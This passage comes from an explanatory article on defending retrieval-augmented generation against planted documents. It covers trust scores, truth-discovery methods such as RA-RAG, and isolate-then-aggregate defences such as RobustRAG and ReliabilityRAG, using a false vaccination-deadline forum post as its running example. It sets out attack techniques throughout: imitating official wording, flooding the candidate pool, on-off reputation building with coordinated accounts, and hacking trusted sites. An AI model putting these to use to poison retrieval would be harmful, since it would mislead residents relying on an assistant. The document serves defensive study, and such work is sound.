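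Protection against the planted documents improved much less. Their share of the top five fell from 32% to 28%, or from 16 of the 50 places to 14. Results improved for four questions, stayed the same for four and got worse for two. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that for those two, the rule pushed down honest documents with low priors, which let planted ones move up. Relevant documents gained 12 places in total while planted ones lost only two, so the gain in relevance is weak evidence of better safety.

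The test also favoured the defence, because every planted document was correctly labelled low-trust. When the researchers gave planted documents false high-trust labels, the rule was less effective at suppressing them.

A sensitivity test on four of the questions varied the gap between the highest and lowest priors. Without priors, 50% of the top five results were relevant. A gap of 0.25 raised that to 55%, and the original gap of 0.65 raised it to 80%. Widening the gap to 0.89 brought no further gain, so the exact values may matter little once the gap is wide enough, at least for relevance. The percentages are based on only 20 results, five for each question, and the published comparison does not include results for the planted documents. The researchers call their results exploratory.

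They also tried an optional step that raises a document's trust if its nearest neighbours in the index are trustworthy. It made little difference in their small collection, but an attacker could exploit it by imitating official wording. Suppose a forum post closely resembles three government passages, with a similarity of 0.80 to each. For each neighbour, the step adds a tenth of its prior multiplied by its similarity, so the post's trust rises from 0.40 to about 0.62. In TrustRank, by contrast, a page gains trust only if a trusted site links to it.

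### The vaccination question in numbers

Suppose the forum post about 31 August has a similarity of 0.90 to the resident's question because it repeats the question almost word for word. The government page, written in official language, has a similarity of 0.60. The post would rank first by similarity alone. With the priors above, the post scores 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 and the government page scores 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, so the government page ranks first.

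An operator can adjust how much trust counts by raising it to a power $a$. At $a = 0$ trust has no effect, and larger values give it more influence. The forum post still wins if

$$0.90 \times 0.40^a > 0.60 \times 0.90^a$$

This rearranges to $1.5 > 2.25^a$. Since 2.25 is the square of 1.5, the post ranks above the government page when $a$ is below 0.5. At $a = 1$, the government page ranks higher as long as the post is less than 2.25 times as similar to the question.

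Suppose the attacker puts the same text on a blog that the newspaper hosts for its readers. If the operator scores whole domains, the post gets the newspaper's trust score of 0.75. Its final score is then 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675, which ranks it above the government page. If the readers' blogs had a separate trust score of 0.40, the post would drop back to 0.36. In this case, the choice between scoring whole domains and scoring their sections separately matters more than any fine-tuning of the numbers.

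Some systems add trust and similarity instead of multiplying them. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a weighted sum, $\alpha$ times trust plus $(1-\alpha)$ times similarity. In the example, the government page ranks higher if $\alpha$ is above 0.375. But with a sum, high trust can make up for irrelevance. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a government page about bus timetables with a similarity of 0.10 would score 0.50, while a forum post about vaccination with a similarity of 0.55 would score 0.475. Multiplication would rank the post higher, with 0.22 against 0.09 for the bus page.

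Neither formula removes the planted post. If only six passages in the city's index mention the closing date, the post may well stay in the top five with its score of 0.36, and the answering model will still read it. An attacker could also fill the candidate pool with fifteen posts that all match the question better than the official notice, and the notice would then never reach the step where its trust score could raise its rank.

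### Setting a minimum score

The operator can keep the post from reaching the model entirely by setting a minimum trust score. For questions about medicines, fees or deadlines, the assistant might use only sources that score at least 0.70. That keeps the government site and the newspaper but excludes the clinic's blog and the forum. The system should apply the minimum before it picks the best $k$ passages. Otherwise, planted posts could fill most of the $k$ places, leaving few passages after the filter removes them.

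A minimum trust score reduces the number of questions a service can answer. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) explains that a service can trust a curated collection but the collection won't answer every question, while open web search finds something on almost anything, at uneven quality. If only the clinic's blog mentions that the clinic has run out of a vaccine, a minimum of 0.70 hides the news from residents. It therefore makes sense to reserve the minimum for questions where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. The minimum also works only if scores are assigned to the right unit, since a post that inherits 0.75 from the newspaper would pass.

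### Showing the score to the model

A gentler option is to keep every passage and tell the answering model how much to trust each one. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation* also does this, by printing each document's score next to it and instructing the model to rely more on documents with higher scores. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) goes further and trains models to use a credibility label attached to each document.

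Without such training, labels seem to have little effect. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested them on corrupted search results and instructed models to take the labels into account. One model adopted the corrupted result 81.9% of the time when there was no label. A reliability score of 0.10 lowered this only to 80.4%, and a score of 0.95 raised it to 82.8%. Words had a slightly larger effect than numbers, with 78.0% for "Low" and 83.4% for "High". Attributing the result to Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X changed the rate by less than one percentage point. In another small trial, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model judge how trustworthy its documents were before it rewrote its answers, and a measure of answer quality rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

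Telling a model that its labels are reliable can also make its results worse when an attacker controls those labels. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) includes a pilot in which a model scored scientific passages, some of them under unrelated titles. One prompt described the titles as reliable, and another warned that they might not be. The misleading titles lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by about 5 percentage points more under the first prompt than under the second. The same kind of instruction had no detectable effect on a model specialised for computer code, so the result may not apply to every system.

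An operator who has a trust score is therefore better off using it to rank results, or as a minimum score for retrieval, before any text reaches the model. The operator can also add a trust label, as long as the operator's own software writes it.

### What models trust without being told

Trust scores are needed partly because language models don't judge sources well on their own. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with real web pages on each side. They gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and recorded which side it took. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective did not help a passage win and sometimes hurt it. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question helped substantially, and attackers do the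 same thing to get a passage retrieved.

Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and dates, so their models saw only the text. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) later gave 13 open-weight models conflicting claims about invented people and places, each attributed to an invented source. Overall, the models favoured government bodies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. That order matches the tiers an operator would probably choose, but when the same social media user's claim appeared twice, the models preferred it to the government's. Instructing the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition usually did not restore the original order. Extra training of one small model worked better, reducing the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

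Models do much worse at telling reliable news outlets from unreliable ones. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for a number, told them that a named news outlet had given a different one, and measured how much they changed their answers. The 132 outlets came from Lin and colleagues' combined ratings. The models changed their answers more for the more reliable of two outlets 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that treated all outlets alike. An outlet's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. GPT-5 was better than older models at recognising claims closer to the truth, but no better at recognising reliable outlets.

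Asking the models to rate the outlet first helped a little. Their ratings correlated moderately with the experts' (0.41), so the models had some information about the outlets but used it poorly. This fits Schuster's results if models have learned broad categories, such as "government" and "social media user", but not how to weigh sources within a category. That explanation is only a guess, because the two tests also differ in other ways.

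Brand names also matter. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models matching articles under different names and found strong preferences for some sources, especially in the larger models. Some preferences were sensible, such as choosing the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Others were erratic. Models treated "established in" a certain year differently from the equivalent age in years, and some favoured social media accounts with fewer followers. The researchers warn that attackers could exploit these preferences by imitating a trusted name.

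Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested that kind of imitation on 13 models that search the web. For 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, they replaced the top search result with a page from an invented institution with made-up credentials. The page recommended a product or service of the attacker's choice. On average, the models passed on the recommendation 14.2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini never did, while Gemini 3 Flash did 27.3% of the time. None of the study's attack types puts the same claim on an ordinary-looking page, so it's hard to tell how much the false credentials contributed.

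Medical language seems to have a similar effect. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a test in which 20 models accepted errors in realistic hospital discharge notes more often than errors in social media conversations. The models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall and almost 47% of those in discharge notes, according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*. For the health assistant, a forum post written like a doctor's letter might therefore be more dangerous than a casual one.

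Invented references have a less predictable effect. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models by attaching real and invented references to true and false claims. An invented reference on a true claim raised the error rate by 3 to 22 percentage points, often because the model rejected a correct fact. On false claims, invented references made three models err less often and three err more often. The journal's prestige hardly mattered. Attackers therefore can't rely on invented references to make a lie more convincing, and operators can't assume that real ones will keep a model accurate.

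### New sources, minority voices and hacked sites

Any system that rewards reputation puts newcomers at a disadvantage. More than a third of the sites in the TrustRank test had no links from other sites, so unless they were seeds, they scored zero regardless of quality. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's table, an unknown source starts at 0.35, below a public forum. They also tested updating these starting scores after each question, using the known correct answers as feedback. Government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995, but source types that never reached the top five kept their starting scores, so a low score can prevent a source from ever earning a better one.

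Schuster and colleagues raise a more political objection. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but point out that special interests can capture institutions and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. For example, a city department might insist that its vaccination sites are accessible while disabled residents report on the forum that they are not.

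A low trust score matters mainly when passages compete. If the clinic's blog is the only source on some subject, its passage might have a similarity of 0.90 and a trust score of 0.50, for a final score of 0.45. It would still rank above an off-topic government page with a similarity of 0.30 and a trust score of 0.90, which would score only 0.27. A minimum score would remove the blog's passage, which is another reason to use minimums sparingly. Trust scores can also vary by subject. The clinic knows its own opening hours better than the newspaper does, and residents know better than the city whether they could get through the door. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that such subject-by-subject ratings don't exist at scale, but an operator with four sources can write them by hand.

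Hacked sites are harder to deal with, because a high score then helps the attacker. If somebody placed the August text on the government site, it would score 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, well above the genuine notice at 0.54. This is a real danger, since the scam phone numbers described in September 2026 appeared on some government and university websites. Scoring sections of a site separately would help if the attacker could reach only a comment page or an old upload folder, but not if the attacker could edit the notice itself.

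Even then, the score makes the attack more difficult. The attacker has to break into a trusted site or find a part of one that accepts text from outsiders, whereas without the score, a false date posted from a free forum account would carry as much weight as the official one. But a high score should never exempt a page from other checks. A sudden change to an official closing date deserves a closer look because the assistant will rely on it.

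## Can trust scores be learned from how often sources agree?

An operator with four sources can set their trust scores by judgement, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon did for their source types, but this is impractical with thousands of sources. Truth discovery methods estimate each source's reliability from how sources agree and conflict, usually without anyone checking the facts. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) contrasts these methods with a plain vote, which treats all sources alike.

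*From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compares methods that share two rules. A source that often makes true claims gets a high score, and a claim is more likely to be true if high-scoring sources make it. Each rule needs the result of the other, so programs start with a guess, usually that all sources are equally reliable, and apply the two rules in turn until the scores stop changing.

Trust scores can be learned from agreement because the vaccination programme has one right closing date and many possible wrong ones. Sources that check the date will all give 30 June, while careless ones will tend to make different mistakes. Agreement is therefore evidence of accuracy as long as the sources make their mistakes independently, but copied or coordinated pages share mistakes.

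### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied the idea to a large part of the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They used 16 extraction programs to turn web pages into simple facts, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Their July 2014 collection held 2.8 billion of these facts from more than two billion pages.

By default, the calculation assumes that every source is right 80% of the time. It works out how probable each stated fact is, given which sources state it, then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its facts. A source with accuracy $A$ adds

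$$\ln\frac{nA}{1-A}$$

to the score of the answer it gives, where $n$ is the number of possible wrong answers. In one example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. If every page is 60% accurate and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page adds 2.7, so the totals are 10.8 and 5.4. The scores are logarithms, so this gap makes the American answer 99.5% probable. A page with 90% accuracy would add 4.5, which means that two mediocre pages could still outvote it.

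The extraction programs misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong. If every misreading counted against the page, good sites would look unreliable, so Dong and colleagues also estimated the accuracy of the programs. A RAG system has a similar problem when its language model misreads a passage.

Many pages also provided too little evidence. About 74% of web addresses yielded fewer than five facts, so one version of the method pooled such pages with others from the same site. The team scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million of the collection's 26 million websites.

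The researchers examined 100 random websites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, like a Hindi film site stating that its films are in Hindi, and none failed because its facts were false. The trust scores also differed greatly from PageRank. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

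Setting the starting accuracies from Freebase, a public database of facts, cut the average squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied much of the answer key, so the gain might be smaller for facts that aren't in Freebase.

Knowledge-Based Trust relies on many sources stating the same facts. Many sources give a president's nationality, but only a few passages in the city's index mention the closing date.

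### How RA-RAG estimates reliability

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) adapts truth discovery to RAG. Its system, RA-RAG, estimates each source's reliability in advance, then weights the sources' answers by those estimates.

The process starts with test questions based on the sources' documents, and nobody has to supply the correct answers. For example, a forum post about an August deadline for free vaccinations might lead to the question "When does the free vaccination programme end?"

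For each question, the system searches every source separately, and a language model writes one answer per source using only that source's documents. If the whole forum counts as one source, it gets one answer however many of its posts match the question, so fifteen forum posts can't crowd out the official notice.

If a source has nothing relevant, the model should answer "I don't know", but models often answer from memory instead. The source would then get credit for a fact it never published. RA-RAG uses a second model to check that the documents support the answer, and replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know". When Hwang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B irrelevant documents, it still answered 26% of trivia questions correctly. The check cut this to 4%. With factual documents, the check also removed a few good answers, reducing the share of correct answers from 96.4% to 94.3%.

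Another model groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "30 June" and "the last day of June". The system then takes a weighted majority vote, counting each source's answer in proportion to its weight. All weights start at 1, so the first vote is an ordinary majority vote.

The winning answers then serve as the answer key. The estimated reliability of source $i$ is

$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{\text{number of its answers that match the winning answer}}{\text{number of questions it answered}}$$

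Questions for which the source's answer was "I don't know" do not count. The new weight is $v_i = N\hat{w}_i - 1$, where $N$ is the number of possible answers. Hwang and colleagues set $N$ to the number of sources, since each could give a different answer. For yes/no questions, $N$ is 2, so the weight is twice the accuracy minus 1, and a source whose answers are random gets a weight of zero. The system votes again with the new weights and repeats the process until the weights settle or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

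### Tests with simulated sources

For their harshest test, the researchers built nine artificial sources from factual passages and false documents written by GPT-4o-mini. Each source was right either 90% or 10% of the time and covered 60% of the questions. The system used 200 questions to estimate reliability and answered another 1,400 as the test. These are the accuracies on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B:

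| Sources with 10% reliability | Ordinary RAG | Equal vote | RA-RAG | Vote using the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 of 9 | 50.3% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| 5 of 9 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 of 9 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did about as well as a vote that used the sources' true reliabilities. With seven bad sources and two good ones, a vote that counted every source equally was right only a third of the time, but RA-RAG gave the good sources enough weight to match the vote that used the true reliabilities.

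RA-RAG could learn from such a poor answer key because the bad sources rarely agreed. GPT-4o-mini had written nine wrong answers to each question, and a source that was due to be wrong received one at random. With seven bad sources, an average of 1.5 sources gave the right answer and 3.9 gave a wrong one, but the wrong votes were split among nine answers, so each got only about 0.4. If all seven bad sources had given the same wrong answer, it would usually have won the first vote, and the next round would have increased their weights. The test therefore shows that RA-RAG can cope with many unreliable sources, but not that it can resist bad sources that coordinate their answers.

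Asking every source about every question is expensive, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and works down the list until four have given relevant answers. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to 8.7 and the cost from 9.6 cents to less than a tenth of a cent. Accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%, compared with 68.9% when the four most reliable sources were chosen without checking relevance. With five sources, the method cut calls by only 2.6%, so it would hardly help the health assistant.

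On a single graphics card, estimating how reliable the sources were took just under five minutes for five sources and almost 15 hours for 1,000. An operator has to repeat this only when refreshing the scores.

### Three real sources

Hwang and colleagues also scored two unnamed politicians and an X account that shares breaking news. They took the politicians' claims and the verdicts on them from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and checked the account's posts themselves. The system turned each claim into a yes/no question and answered it using the top 20 Google News results.

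| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | True reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| X account | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The estimates put the three sources in the right order and were never off by more than 0.08. But the search results may have included published fact-checks of the same claims, which would have made the task much easier. The system judged 93% to 95% of the politicians' claims correctly but only 79.5% of the X posts. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy on X posts to a lack of other coverage of such recent news. Local health information could also lack other coverage.

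### Five questions, six sources

Suppose the operator of the health assistant treats each forum account as a separate source. A is the government site, B the newspaper and C the clinic's blog, while D, E and F are forum accounts. The operator tests all six with five yes/no questions about the vaccination programme. The last is whether the programme ends on 30 June. A and B are always right. C is right on the first four and does not mention the closing date. D, E and F are careless, and all three get the closing date wrong.

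| Question | A | B | C | D | E | F | First vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right, 4 to 2 |
| 2 | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right, 5 to 1 |
| 3 | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | right, 5 to 1 |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right, 4 to 2 |
| 5 | right | right | silent | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong, 3 to 2 |

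The system cannot detect that the fifth result is wrong, so it scores every source against the winning answers. A and B each match four out of five, so their accuracy is 0.8 and their weight is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. C matches on all four of its answers and gets a weight of 1. Each forum account matches three out of five, including the shared mistake, so its accuracy is 0.6 and its weight is 0.2.

In the second vote on question 5, the right answer gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the wrong one gets 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The right answer now wins because the accounts lost weight for their mistakes on the other questions. In the third round, A and B rise to a weight of 1 and the accounts fall to −0.2, so the system now counts an account's "no" as weak evidence for "yes".

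### How good conduct buys trust

Now suppose one person controls D, E and F and uses them to answer the first four questions correctly and lie about the fifth. The false answer again wins the first vote on question 5 by 3 to 2. This time, D, E and F match the winning answer on all five questions and get a weight of 1 each, while A and B fall to 0.6 because they answered question 5 correctly. The false answer wins the second vote by 3 to 1.2, and further rounds change nothing.

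The accounts would not need a perfect record on the other questions. If each got one of those questions wrong, and no two missed the same one, each would have a weight of 0.6 and the lie would still win by 1.8 to 1.2.

An attacker can therefore earn trust with very little effort by copying the clinic's address and opening hours, which are public. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) calls this an on-off attack, in which somebody behaves honestly most of the time to build trust and then abuses it.

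Systems that score documents have failed in related ways. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) found in *AuthRank* that ClaimTrust, an earlier method that passes trust from one document to another, gave false claims high authority when they were mixed with many true ones. In their own system, a language model judges how closely documents agree, and documents gain authority from later ones that continue the same discussion. The system sometimes linked clean documents to poisoned ones, largely because the poisoned ones also contained correct information.

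*TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a system that ranks documents partly by their consistency. On several questions, two models repeated a planted answer and outvoted a third that had answered correctly or pointed out the conflict. Weighting the vote by trust made the system search again instead of accepting the planted answer. But the planted document now had a higher trust rank than the clean one, so the new search discarded the clean document and the outcome stayed the same.

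Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) write in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* that most truth discovery methods assume sources make honest, random mistakes. They studied projects in which many workers estimate the same quantities, and showed that planted workers could substantially increase the errors in the combined estimates. One of their defences divides the workers into groups and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. A few liars with high weights can then distort only their own groups' averages, but the defence still needs most groups to give sound results.

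### Keeping scores up to date

RA-RAG estimates reliability before the system goes into use, so its scores can become outdated. Hwang and colleagues warn that even a reliable source may suddenly publish a lot of false information, for example after someone hacks its account. They recommend periodic updates for now, with continuous updates as a goal for future work. They also expect difficulty with specialised topics, where few other sources exist for comparison, and suggest using expert knowledge there.

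The idea of updating scores as data arrives predates RAG. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (2012) uses the reliability learned so far as the starting point for each new batch, and occasionally recalculates it from all the data. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that truth discovery considers all sources and claims together, whereas a live shared memory must accept or reject each new entry immediately.

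*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang et al., 2025) updates source scores after each answer. Sources gain points for a correct answer, according to how much their documents contributed, and lose points for a wrong one. User feedback or a known answer determines whether the answer is correct, so the method avoids the circularity of truth discovery.

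They tested it on six simulated sources, with between 0% and 100% of the key words replaced at random. After 500 practice questions, accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B was 46.6%, compared with 37.4% without reliability scores and 49.0% with entirely clean sources. The cleanest source's share of the retrieved documents rose from about 40% to over 80%. The gain was only three percentage points when each source covered just some of the questions. Like the weighted sum in the bus timetable example, the ranking rule can favour off-topic documents from reliable sources.

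Random noise is easier to deal with than an attacker, who could also send false feedback. Lu and colleagues record the scores on a blockchain and check that every update belongs to a real query. This makes the record hard to alter secretly, but it cannot show whether a user who marked an answer as correct was honest.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, use a neural network instead of user feedback. It scores each document's credibility, partly by comparing it with documents from other sources. The source's reliability $r$ then moves towards the average credibility $c$ of its latest documents:

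$$r_{\text{new}} = \beta\, r_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\, c$$

A high $\beta$ keeps one bad document from ruining a good source's score, but it also slows the response to a hacked site. With $\beta$ at 0.9, a source with a perfect score that starts publishing only documents with zero credibility would take seven rounds to fall below 0.5, and residents could get the wrong date in the first round.

In tests on medical notes, under an attack like the one in *PoisonedRAG*, honest sources ended with an average reliability of 0.885 and malicious ones with 0.018. Under a subtler attack that made varied changes to genuine text, the averages were 0.818 and 0.287. Wang and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the sources are malicious and that they act independently. The malicious sources' very low scores suggest that they misbehaved throughout, so we can learn little from these results about an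 attacker who builds up trust first.

### Making trust harder to buy

Designers of other reputation systems have tried to stop on-off attacks. In peer-to-peer video streaming, *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) makes trust fall faster after bad behaviour than it rises after good behaviour. *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026) adds a correction that prevents a server from earning high trust after only a few good interactions. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) simulates chip suppliers that behave well for 500,000 transactions and then turn malicious. Their reputations eventually fell, so the earlier good behaviour gave them no long-term advantage.

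An attacker who wants residents to miss a June deadline needs only a short-term advantage. These penalties also work only if the system detects the bad behaviour. When D, E and F lied together, the vote marked their lie as correct, so a harsher penalty would have applied to the government site and the newspaper.

Checking some answers independently can break this circle. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) includes a pilot in which 13 AI agents answered 128 yes/no questions. A majority vote was right 68.2% of the time, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining the answers differed significantly from it. When the researchers used the known answers to half of the questions to choose the best agent, that agent was right 82.6% of the time on the other half. The pilot was unusual because only two of the agents received the passage that the questions were about.

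The operator has to check the right questions. If the operator confirmed only the first four answers by phone, D, E and F would look perfect. Confirming the closing date as well would lower their accuracy to 0.8 and their weights to 0.6, and raise the weights of A and B to 1. The correct date would then win by 2 to 1.8, but the three accounts would keep most of their influence the next time they lied. Separate scores for each subject would stop them from using correct opening hours to gain trust on deadlines, though each score would be based on fewer answers.

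The operator could also limit how much trust a forum account can earn. If each account's weight were capped at 0.3 from the first round, D, E and F would have 0.9 votes in total, against 2 for the government site and the newspaper. The attacker could still outvote them by opening four more accounts, since seven would have 2.1 votes. Limiting the forum's combined weight would prevent this, but it would also give the forum's honest users less say.

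## How can a system require agreement across several documents?

RA-RAG, described above, uses its language model to generate a separate answer from each source. Most RAG systems put all the retrieved passages into one prompt and generate a single answer, so they have no separate answers to count.

### Why one passage can take over a shared prompt

When a model reads ten passages together, one of them can have far more than a tenth of the influence on its answer. A planted passage can repeat its false claim or state that every other date is outdated, and the model may follow it even if the other nine passages contradict it. Xiang and colleagues planted one false text among ten search results and tested two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The attack succeeded on 76% to 80% of questions from RealtimeQA, which covers recent news, and on 37% to 38% of those from Natural Questions.

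The position of the planted passage also matters, and the more harmful position differs between models. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, placed a false passage either first or last in a list of ten. Mistral-7B answered 64% of RealtimeQA questions correctly without an attack, 43% when the false passage came first and 17% when it came last. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 45% when the false passage came first and to 55% when it came last.

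A method called isolate-then-aggregate removes this influence. The system answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages, then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer, however often it repeats itself.

The system must combine the answers carefully, because differently worded answers can mean the same thing. It must also stop one bad answer from swaying the result, or the original problem will recur at this stage.

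### RobustRAG's keyword and decoding methods

Xiang and colleagues built RobustRAG, the first defence of this kind with a mathematical guarantee. It has two ways of combining answers.

The keyword method works on short answers from any model:

1. The model answers the question once from each passage, and says "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. Software discards the "I don't know" replies and extracts the keywords and key phrases from the rest.
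3. It counts how many answers contain each keyword. A keyword counts once per answer, so repetition gains an attacker nothing.
4. It drops every keyword whose count is below a threshold.
5. The model answers the question again from the surviving keywords, in alphabetical order, without seeing any passages.

The threshold is $\min(\alpha n, \beta)$, where $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short questions, Xiang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\beta$ to 3. Suppose the health assistant retrieves ten passages. Five give the closing date as 30 June, a forum post gives 31 August and four don't mention it. With six usable answers, the threshold is 1.2, so a keyword must appear in at least two answers. The system therefore keeps "30 June", which has a count of five, and discards "31 August".

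With five usable answers or fewer, though, the threshold is 1 or lower, so every keyword passes. The model then receives both dates without their counts. An operator with a small index would need a higher $\alpha$, which could remove correct details that only one passage mentions.

The decoding method suits longer answers, where a few keywords would leave out too much. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each by assigning a probability to every possible token. RobustRAG calculates these probabilities separately for each passage and adds them up. If the probabilities for "June" are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 across three passages, and those for "August" are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9, then "June" has the higher total, 1.8 to 1.05. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

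If the top token leads by no more than a set margin $\eta$, the system uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages. This works well in biographies, where many words follow from the rest of the sentence. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set $\eta$ to zero, because a model can't guess an answer such as a closing date from grammar.

### What the certificate guarantees

Testing a defence against known attacks can make it look safer than it is, since somebody may later find a better attack. RobustRAG's certificate covers every text an attacker could plant, up to a fixed number of passages. It holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defence.

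For the keyword method, the proof sorts keywords by how many clean answers contain them. Suppose the threshold is two and the attacker controls one passage. A keyword in two or more clean answers always survives, and one in no clean answer never does, because the attacker can raise its count only to one. The attacker can choose whether a keyword in exactly one clean answer survives. The software runs the model on every combination of these borderline keywords and certifies the question if all the resulting answers are correct. If there are more than 15 of them, there are too many combinations to try, so the software counts the question as uncertified.

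In 2024, the keyword method with Mistral-7B answered 71% of 100 RealtimeQA questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for the same model without the defence. Its certified accuracy was 38%, meaning that for 38 questions, no single planted passage among ten could have made the answer wrong. Some of the other questions may also have been safe, but the method could not prove it. On Natural Questions, certified accuracy was between 26% and 36%, depending on the model and the method.

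Actual attacks did much less damage than the worst case. Xiang and colleagues summarise the improvement as a fall in attack success from over 90% to about 10%, but the figures above 90% come mostly from planted instructions. The success rate for plain false texts started lower, at 37% to 80% on the two sets of short questions, and fell to between 3% and 15%.

The certificate measures how robust a system is on a benchmark. Calculating it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean, and the city has neither when a resident asks a new question. The operator could calculate it for a few dozen questions with verified answers, but the result would not show whether the reply to a resident's new question is safe.

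### The counting rule

A plain majority vote shows most clearly how much protection agreement can give. Suppose $n$ retrieved passages support the right answer and none supports the attacker's. The attacker then plants $m$ passages, each of which pushes one of the supporting passages out of the results. The right answer has $n-m$ votes left and the false one has $m$, so the right answer wins only if

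$$n - m > m$$

The right answer wins only if the attacker controls fewer than half as many passages as originally supported it. For example, if five passages give 30 June as the end date of the vaccination programme and a planted passage replaces one of them, the right date wins by 4 to 1. With two replaced, it still wins by 3 to 2, but with three replaced, it loses by 3 to 2.

The attacker needs twice as many planted passages if they push out irrelevant passages instead of supporting ones. The right answer then keeps all its votes and wins if $n > m$, so five supporting passages would outvote four planted ones. If an honest passage gives the August date by mistake, the attacker needs one fewer planted passage.

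Real search results contain far fewer supporting passages than the five in these examples. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, the correct answer appeared word for word in 26% of the search results for each question in RealtimeQA, 31% in Natural Questions and 19% in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. That is about two or three results out of ten. If a planted passage replaces one of three supporting passages, the right answer still wins 2 to 1, but if it replaces one of two, the result is a tie. This probably explains part of the gap between RobustRAG's clean accuracy and its certified accuracy.

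Retrieving more passages helps if they add support. Xiang and colleagues found that clean and certified accuracy rose with the number of passages, but more slowly beyond ten because lower-ranked results contained little new information. Certified accuracy fell to zero when the attacker controlled five of ten passages.

The rule gives every passage one vote, whereas RA-RAG gives each source one and weights it by learned trust.

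### ReliabilityRAG looks for the largest consistent set

RobustRAG's keyword method discards most of what the passages say. ReliabilityRAG, by Shen and colleagues, is designed to keep more of it by using the separate answers only to choose passages. The system first asks the model for one answer per passage and drops the passages that yield "I don't know". A smaller model then estimates the probability that each pair of answers is contradictory, and the system treats the pair as contradictory if that probability is above 0.5.

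The results form a graph in which each passage is a point and a line joins every contradictory pair. The system looks for the largest group of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. Finding it takes exponentially longer as the graph grows, but 20 passages have only about a million subsets, which a computer can check in milliseconds. The answering model then receives the full text of the passages in that group.

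In the vaccination example, the government notice, the newspaper and the clinic's blog might give 30 June while two forum posts give 31 August. Each June passage contradicts both forum posts. The three June passages form the largest consistent group, so the forum posts never reach the answering model.

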